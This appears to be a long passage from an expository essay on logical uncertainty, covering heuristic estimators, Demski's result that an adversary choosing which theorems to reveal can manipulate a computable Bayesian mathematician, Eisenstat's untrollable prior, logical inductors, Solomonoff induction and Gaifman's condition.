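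For the similar equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the method also predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but the method was right, and the smallest solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

A trader who knew only that the method usually works would have bet on a solution in both cases. The formula for cubes is a reason to treat the two cases differently, and one can see that without a long record of similar formulas.

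But these estimates also leave out how often such arguments fail, which a record of past arguments can show. The first argument, applied to pairs x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes with probability 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu say that their probabilities measure only luck, not the chance that someone will find a relation the argument missed. A market can estimate this chance from experience. If one in fifty such arguments fails, and nobody can tell in advance which, the market should price their conclusions at about 98 cents. The complaint is right about a single conjecture, for which the criterion guarantees no particular price at any given time. But someone who has an argument for a conjecture still needs to know how often similar arguments fail.

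### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that evaluates such arguments the way a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess at the expression's value. Neither program searches for arguments itself.

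*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

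Correct arguments can make the estimate worse along the way. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could show it only the proofs for √101 and √104, whose digits are 5 and 9. The estimate would rise to 95, further from 78 than before. The 2022 paper accepts that this can happen with any estimator, however good, and instead requires the following:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
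2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. Without a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

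The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, since nobody has defined exactly what counts as irrelevant or as a reason.

The second condition fails if an estimator evaluates each expression separately. Suppose it uses only proven upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best ones. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0. This is the same kind of mistake as the sum of 1.3 for φ_n and "not φ_n". Under the presumption of independence, each product would get 1/4.

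The best candidate in the 2022 paper, *cumulant propagation*, estimates the average output of a formula when its inputs are random. It goes through the formula one operation at a time and tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, treating all others as zero. It meets every condition except the third. It can give a negative estimate for X², although a square is never negative. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would lose information, and a simple version of this repair would break the second condition. In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

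The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the example with square roots, before the estimator sees the proof for √101, its guess about what it will say afterwards should be 90, its present estimate. If it expected to say 91, it should say 91 already. In symbols, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, and G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given Π, then

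G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors, whose expectation on day n of a sentence's later price approaches that day's price. Their result concerns sequences in the limit, whereas the 2024 principle would apply to each expression separately and to every set of arguments.

An estimator could cheat to meet this condition by using a special rule for expressions that describe its own output. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also study *accuracy*, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a given collection of expressions. A stronger form also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with certain other quantities, called predictors. Accuracy is again a test over many cases. They set out to judge the argument for one expression but found it easier to define good judgement for a whole population of expressions.

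Even so, accuracy can be hard to achieve. One of their two test problems is to estimate the average product of several jointly normal random quantities. They prove that computing an accurate estimate of the simplest (linear) kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. An estimator of this kind therefore can't always be both fast and accurate in this sense, unless problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable have fast solutions. They conjecture that no accurate estimator for this problem is practical to compute, but show that approximate accuracy is possible under certain assumptions about the predictors. These results don't rule out an estimator that meets the six conditions of 2022.

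## Updating a single joint distribution on each new proof

Someone who chose which proofs to show a heuristic estimator could push its estimate away from the truth without showing it anything false. The same problem affects Bayesian conditioning, the most familiar way of learning from evidence. A Bayesian starts with one joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of truth values, and conditions it on whatever she learns.

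A reasoner can't learn mathematics by updating on proofs if she already gives every theorem probability 1, but she can if her distribution has to respect only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A simple distribution of this kind tosses a fair coin for every sentence that isn't built from shorter ones with these three words. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4" then starts at probability 1/2, so a proof of it raises its probability. A proof can also change the probabilities of other sentences, including some that may never be proved.

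### How a proved implication changes its premise

Suppose that A has probability 0.5, that B has probability 0.2 if A is true, and that someone then proves A → B. The proof rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 0.4. The remaining cases have total probability 0.6, and those where A is true make up 0.1 of it, so the probability of A falls to 1/6.

Later a proof of A ∨ C arrives, where C has probability 0.2 if A is false. This rules out the case where A and C are both false, and A returns to 0.5:

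| | At the start | After a proof of A → B | After a proof of A ∨ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A but not B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C but not A | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| neither A nor C | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Probability of A** | **0.5** | **1/6** | **0.5** |

A proof that an axiom implies something implausible is often a good reason to doubt the axiom. For example, the Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less sure of the axiom.

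But suppose that B is itself a theorem, and that C is the same sentence as B. Together, A → B and A ∨ B say no more than B does. Someone who learned B directly would have kept A at 0.5, because B was equally likely with or without A, while someone who has heard only the weaker claim A → B puts A at 1/6. The order of the proofs doesn't affect her probabilities once she has heard the same finite set of theorems, but it can greatly affect them along the way.

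### The troll

Abram Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary can exploit this without ever lying. The troll, as he calls the adversary, decides which theorems of PA to reveal and when. The result has three assumptions about the mathematician's distribution P:

1. A program can compute P.
2. P respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
3. P gives no theorem of PA probability 0, since otherwise she couldn't condition on it.

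The troll can then take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and drive it as low or as high as he likes. The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, goes as follows:

1. No program can answer yes to every theorem of PA and no to every refutable sentence, if it must also give some answer to every other sentence.
2. Consider a program that computes the probability of each sentence given x, and answers yes if this is above 1/2. It must get some theorem or some refutable sentence wrong. If it gets a theorem t wrong, t has probability at most 1/2 given x. If it gets a refutable sentence wrong, the negation of that sentence is a theorem with probability below 1/2 given x. Either way there is a theorem t with probability at most 1/2 given x, and the troll can find it by going through the theorems one by one.
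3. The troll reveals x → t, which is a theorem because t is. This rules out no case where x is false, but it removes at least half the probability of the cases where x is true. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
4. The new distribution still meets all three assumptions, so he can do it again.

If a program can only approximate P, the same argument works with a figure slightly above 1/2. To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers that of "not x" in the same way, by revealing theorems of the form x ∨ t. If each theorem exactly halves or doubles the odds of x, ten halvings lower its probability from 50% to below 0.1%, and twenty doublings then raise it above 99.9%.

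The swings can go on forever only if x never reaches exactly 0 or 1, where no further theorem could move it. Demski shows that there are always some sentences whose probabilities never reach either value. If every sentence's probability eventually did, a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting to see which value each one reached, and no program can do that. The troll can also insert his theorems into any existing list, so the mathematician still hears everything on that list and her probabilities still don't settle.

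Each swing uses up probability. In the example, only 0.6 of the original distribution is left after the first proof and 0.2 after the second. Any round that takes a sentence from 1/2 to 1/6 and back must rule out at least four fifths of what was left. If the mathematician had given even 1% probability to the theorems of PA all being true, the troll could complete at most two rounds of this size. Endless swings are possible because every computable distribution gives that probability 0.

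### Can the mathematician defend herself?

The troll can also make her nearly certain that a theorem is false, and keep her so until she sees a proof of it. This matters even to someone who dismisses errors about independent sentences because no proof will ever expose them. Demski worries less about real adversaries than about mathematicians who troll themselves through their choice of what to prove next.

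A reader of the post suggests that a proof of "not x implies t" should always come soon after a proof of "x implies t". In the example, this would keep A between 1/6 and 1/2. The two implications together would also prove t, the theorem the troll was holding back. One could reasonably ask an honest colleague to present proofs in this order, but a mathematician who doesn't control the order can't insist on it.

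The mathematician could also take into account who is choosing the proofs. If someone hands you only red balls from a ball pit, you shouldn't conclude that most of the balls are red unless you think he picked them at random. A mathematician who expected to hear mostly evidence against x could discount it in the same way. Demski reports this suggestion but had no good way to model it, and a sequel from May 2016, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, argues that prediction isn't enough. It points out that the troll can use theorems that each lower the odds by much less than half. Sixty-nine theorems that each lower the odds by only 1% will together halve them.

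Changing what the reasoner conditions on does not help much either. Demski first had her condition on "PA has a proof of t" rather than on t itself. He favoured this version because a reasoner who revises her beliefs in some other way might wish beforehand that she would revise them differently. The troll has to work a little harder against this version and can manipulate fewer sentences, but he still succeeds.

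### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian method that no troll can keep swinging. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018) and again, with drawings, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. The starting distribution, or prior, comes from a lottery over sentences:

1. Give every sentence φ some positive chance μ(φ) of being drawn, so that all the chances add up to 1.
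2. Draw sentences one after another, and discard any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone.
3. The probability of φ is the chance that φ comes up at some point in this endless sequence.

The lottery eventually draws either φ or "not φ". Demski had used a similar lottery, and Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of draws as a model of the sequence of proofs. When the first theorem arrives, the mathematician conditions on its being the first sentence drawn, not merely on its being true. She treats the second theorem as the second draw, and so on. The rest of the sequence then comes from the same lottery, excluding only sentences that contradict what she has already heard.

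To see how this weakens the troll's method, suppose that A and "not A" each have a 10% chance of being drawn each time. Twenty other sentences, B_1 to B_20, and their negations have a 1% chance each, and the remaining sentences have a negligible effect. A and each B start at probability 1/2. The troll announces A → B_1, A → B_2 and so on up to A → B_20.

If the mathematician conditioned only on the truth of these implications, the odds of A would fall to about one in a million. Under Eisenstat's method, A fails only if "not A" or the negation of some B is drawn before A. On each draw, the chance of getting one of these is at most 30% and the chance of getting A is 10%, so A still has a probability of at least 1/4.

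The troll can then use other sentences, but the chances in the lottery can't add up to more than 1, so he can't push A's probability below 10% without refuting A. In general, the probability of an unsettled sentence φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ), because either φ or its negation could come up on the next draw.

These bounds don't stop A from moving back and forth between 10% and 90% forever, so convergence needs a further argument. Suppose φ has a 1% chance on each draw. Choose a finite set of sentences, including φ and its negation, large enough that all the sentences outside it have a combined chance of only 0.01%. The lottery then has about a 99% chance of settling φ before it draws any sentence outside the set.

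A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the proofs have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, a new theorem can affect φ only by connecting it to sentences outside the set, which changes the probability of φ by at most about one percentage point. A larger set makes this bound smaller, so the probability of φ converges. The limit depends only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. If all the theorems of PA arrive, the limit is coherent.

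### What the prior doesn't learn

In the discussion of the illustrated version, one reader points out that the bounds protect few sentences. At most a hundred sentences can have a 1% chance in the lottery, so for nearly every sentence the bounds allow swings between 1% and 99%. The swings must eventually stop, but until then a troll can move the probabilities a long way. It is also odd to protect some members of a sequence of similar sentences much better than others because they have a better chance in the lottery.

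A more serious limitation is that the lottery never changes. Whatever kinds of theorem the mathematician has heard, she expects future ones to come from the same fixed chances, apart from those that would now be contradictory. Even after a troll has shown her a thousand carefully selected theorems, she doesn't learn to expect another of the same kind. A logical inductor eventually learns that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, because traders can profit from the pattern, but nothing in Eisenstat's lottery plays the traders' role.

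The prior also requires her to recognize immediately everything that follows by "and", "or" and "not". If a formula combines a thousand simple sentences in a complicated way, checking whether it can be true may take impractically long, yet the prior requires her to be certain of the answer. A logical inductor can be uncertain about such a formula until its traders learn whether it can be true. The lottery also implies that every sentence will eventually be proved or refuted, which is false for every independent sentence.

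In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tries to let the prior learn rules beyond those for "and", "or" and "not". The method randomly draws programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, and drops any that would have rejected the theorems seen so far. The remaining programs then influence which sentences can come next. A useful rule might be to trust the output of a certain program, which would let the mathematician learn to believe that program's claims before they are proved.

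Appel describes the benefits as "handwaving", and a later note to the same post describes a problem. A rule that has held so far may reach a point where it forbids both φ and "not φ". The method handles this by giving a probability close to 1 to the claim that the rule will one day stop applying, even if it is a true rule of logic. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still calls logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

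### Why a logical inductor stops swinging

A logical inductor's prices always converge, because a trader who bought shares below 40 cents and sold them above 60 would exploit any market that kept swinging between the two. The trader looks only at prices, so his strategy doesn't depend on which theorems are proved or when.

Since every deductive process has a logical inductor, this holds even if a troll runs the process. He may read each day's prices before he picks the next day's theorems, as long as a program can carry out his method. The algorithm described earlier also limits how often he can make a price swing. Suppose the trader who buys low and sells high is tenth on the algorithm's list, and makes at least 10 cents on each swing after adjusting his orders to vary continuously. A copy of this trader with a budget of 1 dollar can gain at most 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 dollars. From the day the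 trader joins, the price can therefore make at most about 61,000 such swings, whatever the order of proofs.

The order in which theorems are proved may still affect where a price settles. The price of a decidable sentence converges to 0 or 1 in any order, but the criterion doesn't determine where between 0 and 1 the price of an independent sentence settles. In the algorithm, which traders run out of money, and when, depends on the new theorems, so a different order can leave different traders with money to bet on G. Eisenstat's prior does better in this respect, since its limit depends only on the set of theorems.

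### Conditional prices

A logical inductor doesn't get tomorrow's prices by conditioning today's on the new theorems. But one can still ask what it would believe if ψ were true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the ordinary definition of conditional probability,

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ ∧ ψ) / P_n(ψ),

and set the result to 1 if the ratio is above 1 or if the price of ψ is 0. The first exception matters because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%.

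Even so, they prove that the conditional prices P_n(· | ψ) form a logical inductor for the theory Γ with ψ as an extra axiom. The proof works because a trader can turn a bet at conditional prices into bets at ordinary ones. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10, so that φ costs 20 cents given ψ. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 10 cents and sells a fifth of a share of ψ for 10 cents. If ψ is false, both holdings are worth nothing. If ψ is true, he gains 80 cents when φ is true and loses 20 when it is false, as if he had bought φ at 20 cents. A trader who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market by placing such bets.

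The theorem also covers conditioning on a growing list of sentences. Given an efficiently computable sequence ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, …, conditioning the prices of day n on the first n sentences gives a logical inductor for Γ with the whole sequence added. One can therefore turn a logical inductor for the empty theory into one for PA by conditioning on one more axiom each day.

So a troll who supplies the sentences for conditioning can't cause endless swings either, provided he can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Demski had hoped for a Bayesian method with roughly this property, under which a troll would need more computing power than his victim to succeed, but he thought such a method unlikely to exist. His result doesn't apply to a logical inductor because the inductor's prices keep changing between conditionings, while the Bayesian has to keep to the single distribution it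 started with.

### Solomonoff induction and the axioms of arithmetic

The best-known single distribution for learning from data is the *universal semimeasure* M, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s to predict sequences of zeros and ones. Roughly, M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string σ when its program is chosen by coin tosses. M is called a "semimeasure" because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of σ followed by 0 and σ followed by 1 can add up to less than M(σ). Short programs are more likely than long ones, so M gives simple patterns higher probability. It predicts at least as well as any computable method, apart from a limited total error.

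Garrabrant and colleagues explain why using M for mathematics may go wrong. It seems natural to number all the sentences, read the nth bit as the truth value of the nth sentence, and condition on one more axiom of PA each day. A *completion* of PA is a consistent way of making every sentence true or false that makes all of PA's axioms true. No program can print one, because it would mark every theorem true and every refutable sentence false, which step 1 of the troll argument rules out. A program that uses random coin tosses also has zero chance of printing a completion. M is the distribution of such a program's output, so it gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0.

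The probability of the first n axioms therefore goes to 0 as n grows. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two numbers that both go to 0, and it isn't guaranteed to converge. The same weakness lets a troll go on forever against a computable distribution, although M isn't computable.

The limit prices P∞ of a logical inductor don't have this weakness. Even if it started with no axioms, they give a positive probability to all of PA's axioms being true together. They also do as well as M on M's own ground. Suppose one adds to the language new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on that no axiom mentions, and lets them stand for the bits of a sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

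P∞(σ) > C · M(σ)

for every finite string σ. No such constant works in the other direction, because for some strings P∞ is larger than M by as great a factor as one likes. A program can approach M(σ) through estimates that only ever rise, whereas the prices that approach P∞ may move up and down on the way.

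## Infinite disjunctions and universal statements

If Γ proves a finite disjunction, the limit probabilities of the disjuncts add up to at least 1, even if none of them has a proof. The sentence "There is a number x with the property θ" resembles an infinite disjunction, "θ(0) or θ(1) or θ(2) or ...", but Γ can prove the sentence while the limit probabilities of all the instances add up to less than 1. Similarly, a logical inductor can come to believe each instance of a universal statement without ever becoming certain of the statement itself.

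### An infinite disjunction that falls short

Suppose every proof in PA has a nonzero code number. Let θ(x) be the property "x is 0 and PA is consistent, or x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

PA proves that some number has this property. Either PA is consistent, in which case 0 has it, or PA is inconsistent, in which case the code of some proof of 0 = 1 has it. The instances behave quite differently:

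- θ(0) amounts to G, the sentence that PA is consistent. PA can't prove G. It can't refute G either, provided that it never proves a false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. To refute G, it would have to prove that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, which is such a claim.
- θ(1), θ(2), θ(3) and all the others are refutable. PA can decode the number and check that it isn't a proof of 0 = 1.

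The sentence "some number has θ" therefore has limit probability 1, and every instance after θ(0) has limit probability 0. If G has limit probability 0.7, the limit probabilities of the instances add up to 0.7, which is 0.3 less than the limit probability of "some number has θ".

One can look for the missing 0.3 by replacing all the disjuncts after θ(10) with a single one. PA proves "θ(0), or θ(1), or …, or θ(10), or some number above 10 has θ". This disjunction is finite, so the probabilities of its disjuncts must add up to at least 1, and the last disjunct has the missing 0.3. The last disjunct still has probability 0.3 if one cuts at a million instead, or at any larger number.

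With a finite disjunction, a trader could profit from such a shortfall by buying one share of each disjunct for 70 cents in total. Once the disjunction was on the list of theorems, his shares would together be worth at least 1 dollar in every plausible world. Here he can buy θ(0) for 70 cents and as many of the other instances as he likes for almost nothing. But some worlds in which G is false remain plausible forever, and in those worlds θ(0) is worthless. The shares of the other instances are also worthless there once PA has refuted those instances. If he repeats the purchase every day, his possible losses are unbounded.

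### Witnesses without names

A world can make "some number has θ" true and every instance false without contradiction. Deriving a contradiction would require a proof, and a proof uses only finitely many sentences. No finite number of refuted instances conflicts with the claim that some number has θ, because a later number could still have it.

Since no contradiction follows, PA has a model in which all these sentences hold. The model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus *non-standard numbers* that are larger than all of these and also obey PA's axioms. In a model where G is false, a non-standard number satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Nobody could write out this "proof", since it would be longer than any ordinary one.

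*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives a simpler example, in a language that has only 0 and "the next number after". Its model contains the ordinary numbers and a second chain of numbers that is endless in both directions. A property B holds everywhere except at one point on the second chain. Every number that has a name in the language is an ordinary one and so has B, but "every number has B" is false. A reasoner certain that this was the right model would give each instance probability 1 and the generalization probability 0.

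This is often called a failure of *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The name is slightly misleading here, because the limit prices P∞ define a countably additive probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. As Hutter and colleagues point out, this follows from the compactness of logic. If an infinite list of sentences covers every world in which some sentence φ is true, then finitely many sentences on the list already cover them all. The step from "there is" to the instances fails because some worlds make "some number has θ" true without making any instance true. Those worlds have the missing probability of 0.3.

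### Every instance, but not the generalization

G is itself the universal statement that, for every n, no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has n or fewer symbols. PA can prove the instance for any particular n by checking every string of up to n symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols", where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. They prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to this sentence on day n goes to 1. If f(n) = Ackermann(n, n), nobody could carry out the check or even write the bound in digits. But the sentence can specify the bound with a short program that computes it. The sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the result follows from provability induction.

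The same argument works for theories stronger than PA. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves G, which PA cannot prove. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor given only theorems of PA will still learn to assign high probability to the claim that no ZFC proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction, because PA can also carry out that check.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive alone. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until it found a contradiction would do just as well. But if a theory's shortest contradiction had Ackermann(100, 100) symbols, that program would go on assuming the theory was consistent for longer than anyone could wait. A logical inductor does better. Given an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" goes to 1, however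 long the shortest contradictions are.

None of this brings the limit probability of G to 1, because PA doesn't prove G. The logical inductor comes to trust PA up to any bound that a program can compute, but the generalization covers all bounds at once. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the remaining doubt to non-standard numbers.

### Programs that never halt

A program halts if it stops after some finite number of steps. If it halts, PA can prove this by reproducing the run. So if every program in an efficiently computable sequence halts, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n goes to 1, no matter how long the programs run. If PA can prove of each program that it never halts, the price goes to 0.

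Some programs run forever even though PA can't prove that they do. One example searches through all the proofs of PA and stops at the first one that ends in 0 = 1. It halts if and only if G is false. If the probability of G converges to 0.7, the probability that the program halts converges to 0.3, but the probability that it halts within any fixed number of steps converges to 0. The 0.3 is again the probability assigned to worlds where the program halts after a non-standard number of steps.

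Garrabrant and colleagues prove a timely version of this. For any efficiently computable sequence of programs that never halt, and any computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0 as n grows, whether or not PA can prove that the programs run forever. They say such programs fall into a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that do halt, but only after a very long time.

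Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. The theorems about logical inductors don't conflict with this, because they give no date by which a price is reliable. The price of "this program halts" could stay near 0.3 for a billion days before the program halts.

### Gaifman's demand

Gaifman thought that a good reasoner's probability for a true universal statement should approach 1 as she sees more and more of its instances, and in the end all of them.

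For a reasoner who conditions a single coherent distribution P on the instances, one can see exactly when this happens. Let U be the universal statement. Since U implies all its instances,

P(U | the first n instances) = P(U) / P(the first n instances).

Suppose that P(U) is 0.2 and that the probability of the first n instances falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.21 as n grows. The probability of U given those instances then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to about 0.95. In general, it approaches 1 if P(U) is positive and the probability of the instances converges to P(U). If the probability of the instances levels off at 0.5 in this example, the probability of U given those instances never rises above 0.4, however large n is.

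The requirement that the denominator fall to P(U) is *Gaifman's condition*. It means that the worlds in which every instance is true but U is false have total probability 0. P∞ violates this condition. Each instance of G is a theorem, so P∞ already assigns it probability 1. The denominator is therefore always 1, and conditioning on any number of instances leaves the probability of G at 0.7.

### Why no program can meet it

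A *Π1 sentence* ("pi-one") has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a calculation can check each instance. Goldbach's conjecture and G are examples. A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", again with a checkable ψ. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every x there is a prime y greater than x such that y + 2 is also prime.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied reasoners who become certain of every true Π1 sentence. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved in July 2013 that such reasoners, if they also satisfy some plausible coherence properties, must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

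A sentence about its own price shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose that a program revises its probabilities daily, and that

- the probability of every true Π1 sentence goes to 1
- if the probability of φ goes to 1 and PA proves that φ implies ψ, then the probability of ψ goes to 1 too
- the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1 in the limit.

Gödel's technique gives a sentence λ that says "for every day m there is a later day on which the probability of λ is below 1%". This is a Π2 sentence, because anyone can check the probability of λ on a given day by running the program.

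1. Suppose that λ is false. Then there is a day m after which the probability of λ is always at least 1%.
2. For that m, "the probability of λ is at least 1% on every day after m" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability goes to 1.
3. PA proves that this sentence implies "not λ". So the probability of "not λ" goes to 1, and that of λ goes to 0.
4. But by step 1 the probability of λ never falls below 1% after day m. This is a contradiction, so λ is true.
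5. Since λ is true, its probability falls below 1% again and again, forever. If it has a limit, the limit is at most 1%.

The reasoner therefore nearly rejects a true sentence, if not permanently then at least infinitely often. The same holds for any positive figure smaller than 1%. The sentence is also fairly short, since it needs little more than the text of the reasoner's program.

Garrabrant and colleagues state a stronger conclusion, that no reasoner can be computable, coherent in the limit and certain of every confirmed generalization. Showing this requires a second sentence, ρ. Say that a price "settles below 2/3" on the first day from which it is always below 2/3, and "settles above 1/3" on the first day from which it is always above 1/3. Let ρ be the sentence that ρ's own price settles below 2/3 and does not settle above 1/3 on an earlier day.

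If the price of ρ converges, it must settle below 2/3, above 1/3, or both. Suppose it settles below 2/3 first, or does both on the same day. The claim that it stays below 2/3 from that day on is a true Π1 sentence, so the probability of that claim goes to 1. A finite calculation shows that the price hadn't settled above 1/3 any earlier. Together these two facts imply ρ, so the price of ρ should go to 1, which contradicts its staying below 2/3. If the price settles above 1/3 first, the same reasoning shows that it should go to 0, which contradicts its staying above 1/3. So the price of ρ can't converge, and a reasoner whose probabilities don't converge isn't coherent in the limit.

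A logical inductor avoids this problem by not becoming certain of every true Π1 sentence. Suppose that its price for λ settles at 5 cents. Then λ is false, and for some m the price is at least 1 cent on every day after m. The Π1 sentence expressing this bound for that m implies "not λ", so its limit probability is at most 0.95. The inductor therefore never becomes certain of this sentence, even though PA can prove every instance of it by running the inductor's program.

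### A distribution that meets the demand

Hutter and colleagues construct a distribution that satisfies Gaifman's condition. They consider only *separating* models, in which, roughly, any two properties that differ at all differ at some object that has a name. This excludes the models of PA in which G is false. In those models, "x codes a proof of 0 = 1" differs from a property that nothing has, but only at non-standard numbers, which have no names.

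The construction lists all the sentences that are true in at least one separating model and picks such a model for each. The ith model gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, and so on, and they add up to 1. The probability of φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability because the model picked for it has positive weight. Whenever "some x has θ" is true in one of these models, some named instance is also true in it, so Gaifman's condition holds.

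Hutter and colleagues apply this to the old problem of the black ravens, with the ravens numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. As a reasoner who uses their distribution sees more ravens, all of them black, her probability that all ravens are black goes to 1. They compare her with someone who starts by treating each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin. After seeing a million black ravens, he still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and remains certain that some raven is not black.

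In arithmetic, the distribution gives probability 1 to every true sentence, including G and any other truth that PA cannot prove. This goes far beyond the logical omniscience that troubled Good and Hacking, which covered only theorems. The reason is that, given Peano's axioms, every name for a number stands for an ordinary one, such as 0, 1 or 2. So in a separating model, if any number has a property that the language can express, some ordinary number has it too. Such a model may still contain non-standard numbers, but it makes the same sentences of arithmetic true as the ordinary numbers do. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true sentences of arithmetic. If a program's daily probabilities converged to this distribution, one could use the program to write such a formula, so no program's probabilities can converge to it. Hutter and colleagues acknowledged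 in 2012 that their construction was not an algorithm and said that how to approximate it was an open problem. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Sawin and Demski with showing that it has no computable approximation.

The condition also rules out some consistent claims. Suppose a language has a single name, a, and a single property, p. The sentence "a has p, but something doesn't" is true in many models. In those models the thing without p has no name, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore can't give a positive probability to every consistent sentence, only to those with separating models.

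What counts as an instance also depends on the language. If the language allowed the name "the number that lacks B", the exception on the second chain would have a name, and seeing that 0, 1, 2 and so on all have B would no longer be enough to confirm that every number has B. Hutter and colleagues therefore leave this way of forming names out of their logic.

### Is the gap a defect?

Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent. A logical inductor for PA would assign this a probability that converges to a value below 1, even though its probability for each instance converges to 1. This looks like a failure to draw an obvious conclusion. Goldbach's conjecture might be a similar case. If it were false, a calculation would find an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and PA could reproduce the calculation. So the conjecture is true if PA doesn't refute it.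 A mathematician who learned that PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture would be sure it was true, but the inductor's probability for it would still converge to a value below 1.

Adding an axiom fixes any single case. If G is added, its probability converges to 1. But the new theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the probability of that consistency statement converges to a value below 1.

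The best defence is that a program which becomes certain of all true Π1 sentences must break at least one of the other two rules above or leave some prices unsettled forever. The doubt about G is also useful, because one can condition a logical inductor on any sentence consistent with its theory and get another logical inductor. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so it needs a positive probability for this to work. PA's theorems never exclude non-standard numbers, so a reasoner who learns only from those theorems has no evidence against such numbers.

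A reasoner also doesn't need Gaifman's condition to predict the next case. In the example where P(U) is 0.2 and the probability of the first n instances levels off at 0.5, she never gives U more than 0.4. But she becomes almost certain that each new instance will be true, because the probability of the first n instances hardly changes as n grows. A positive probability for U is enough to ensure this, and a logical inductor gives one to every generalization that its theory doesn't refute. The person who treated ravens as coin tosses failed because he gave the generalization probability 0.

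So it is reasonable to accept a P∞(G) below 1 in exchange for computability. It is harder to defend how loosely the criterion constrains P∞(G) below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the shortest program that prints an independent sentence has k bits, the sentence's limit probability lies between C · 2^(−k) and 1 − C · 2^(−k), for some positive constant C. This leaves almost the whole range open, and the bounds are nearly the same for G and "not G". They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a particularly high probability for G. These theorems allow a logical inductor to assign a limit probability of 0.1 to the consistency of PA, and so 0.9 to the existence of a contradiction, while assigning 1 to the claim that any given proof is not a proof of a contradiction.
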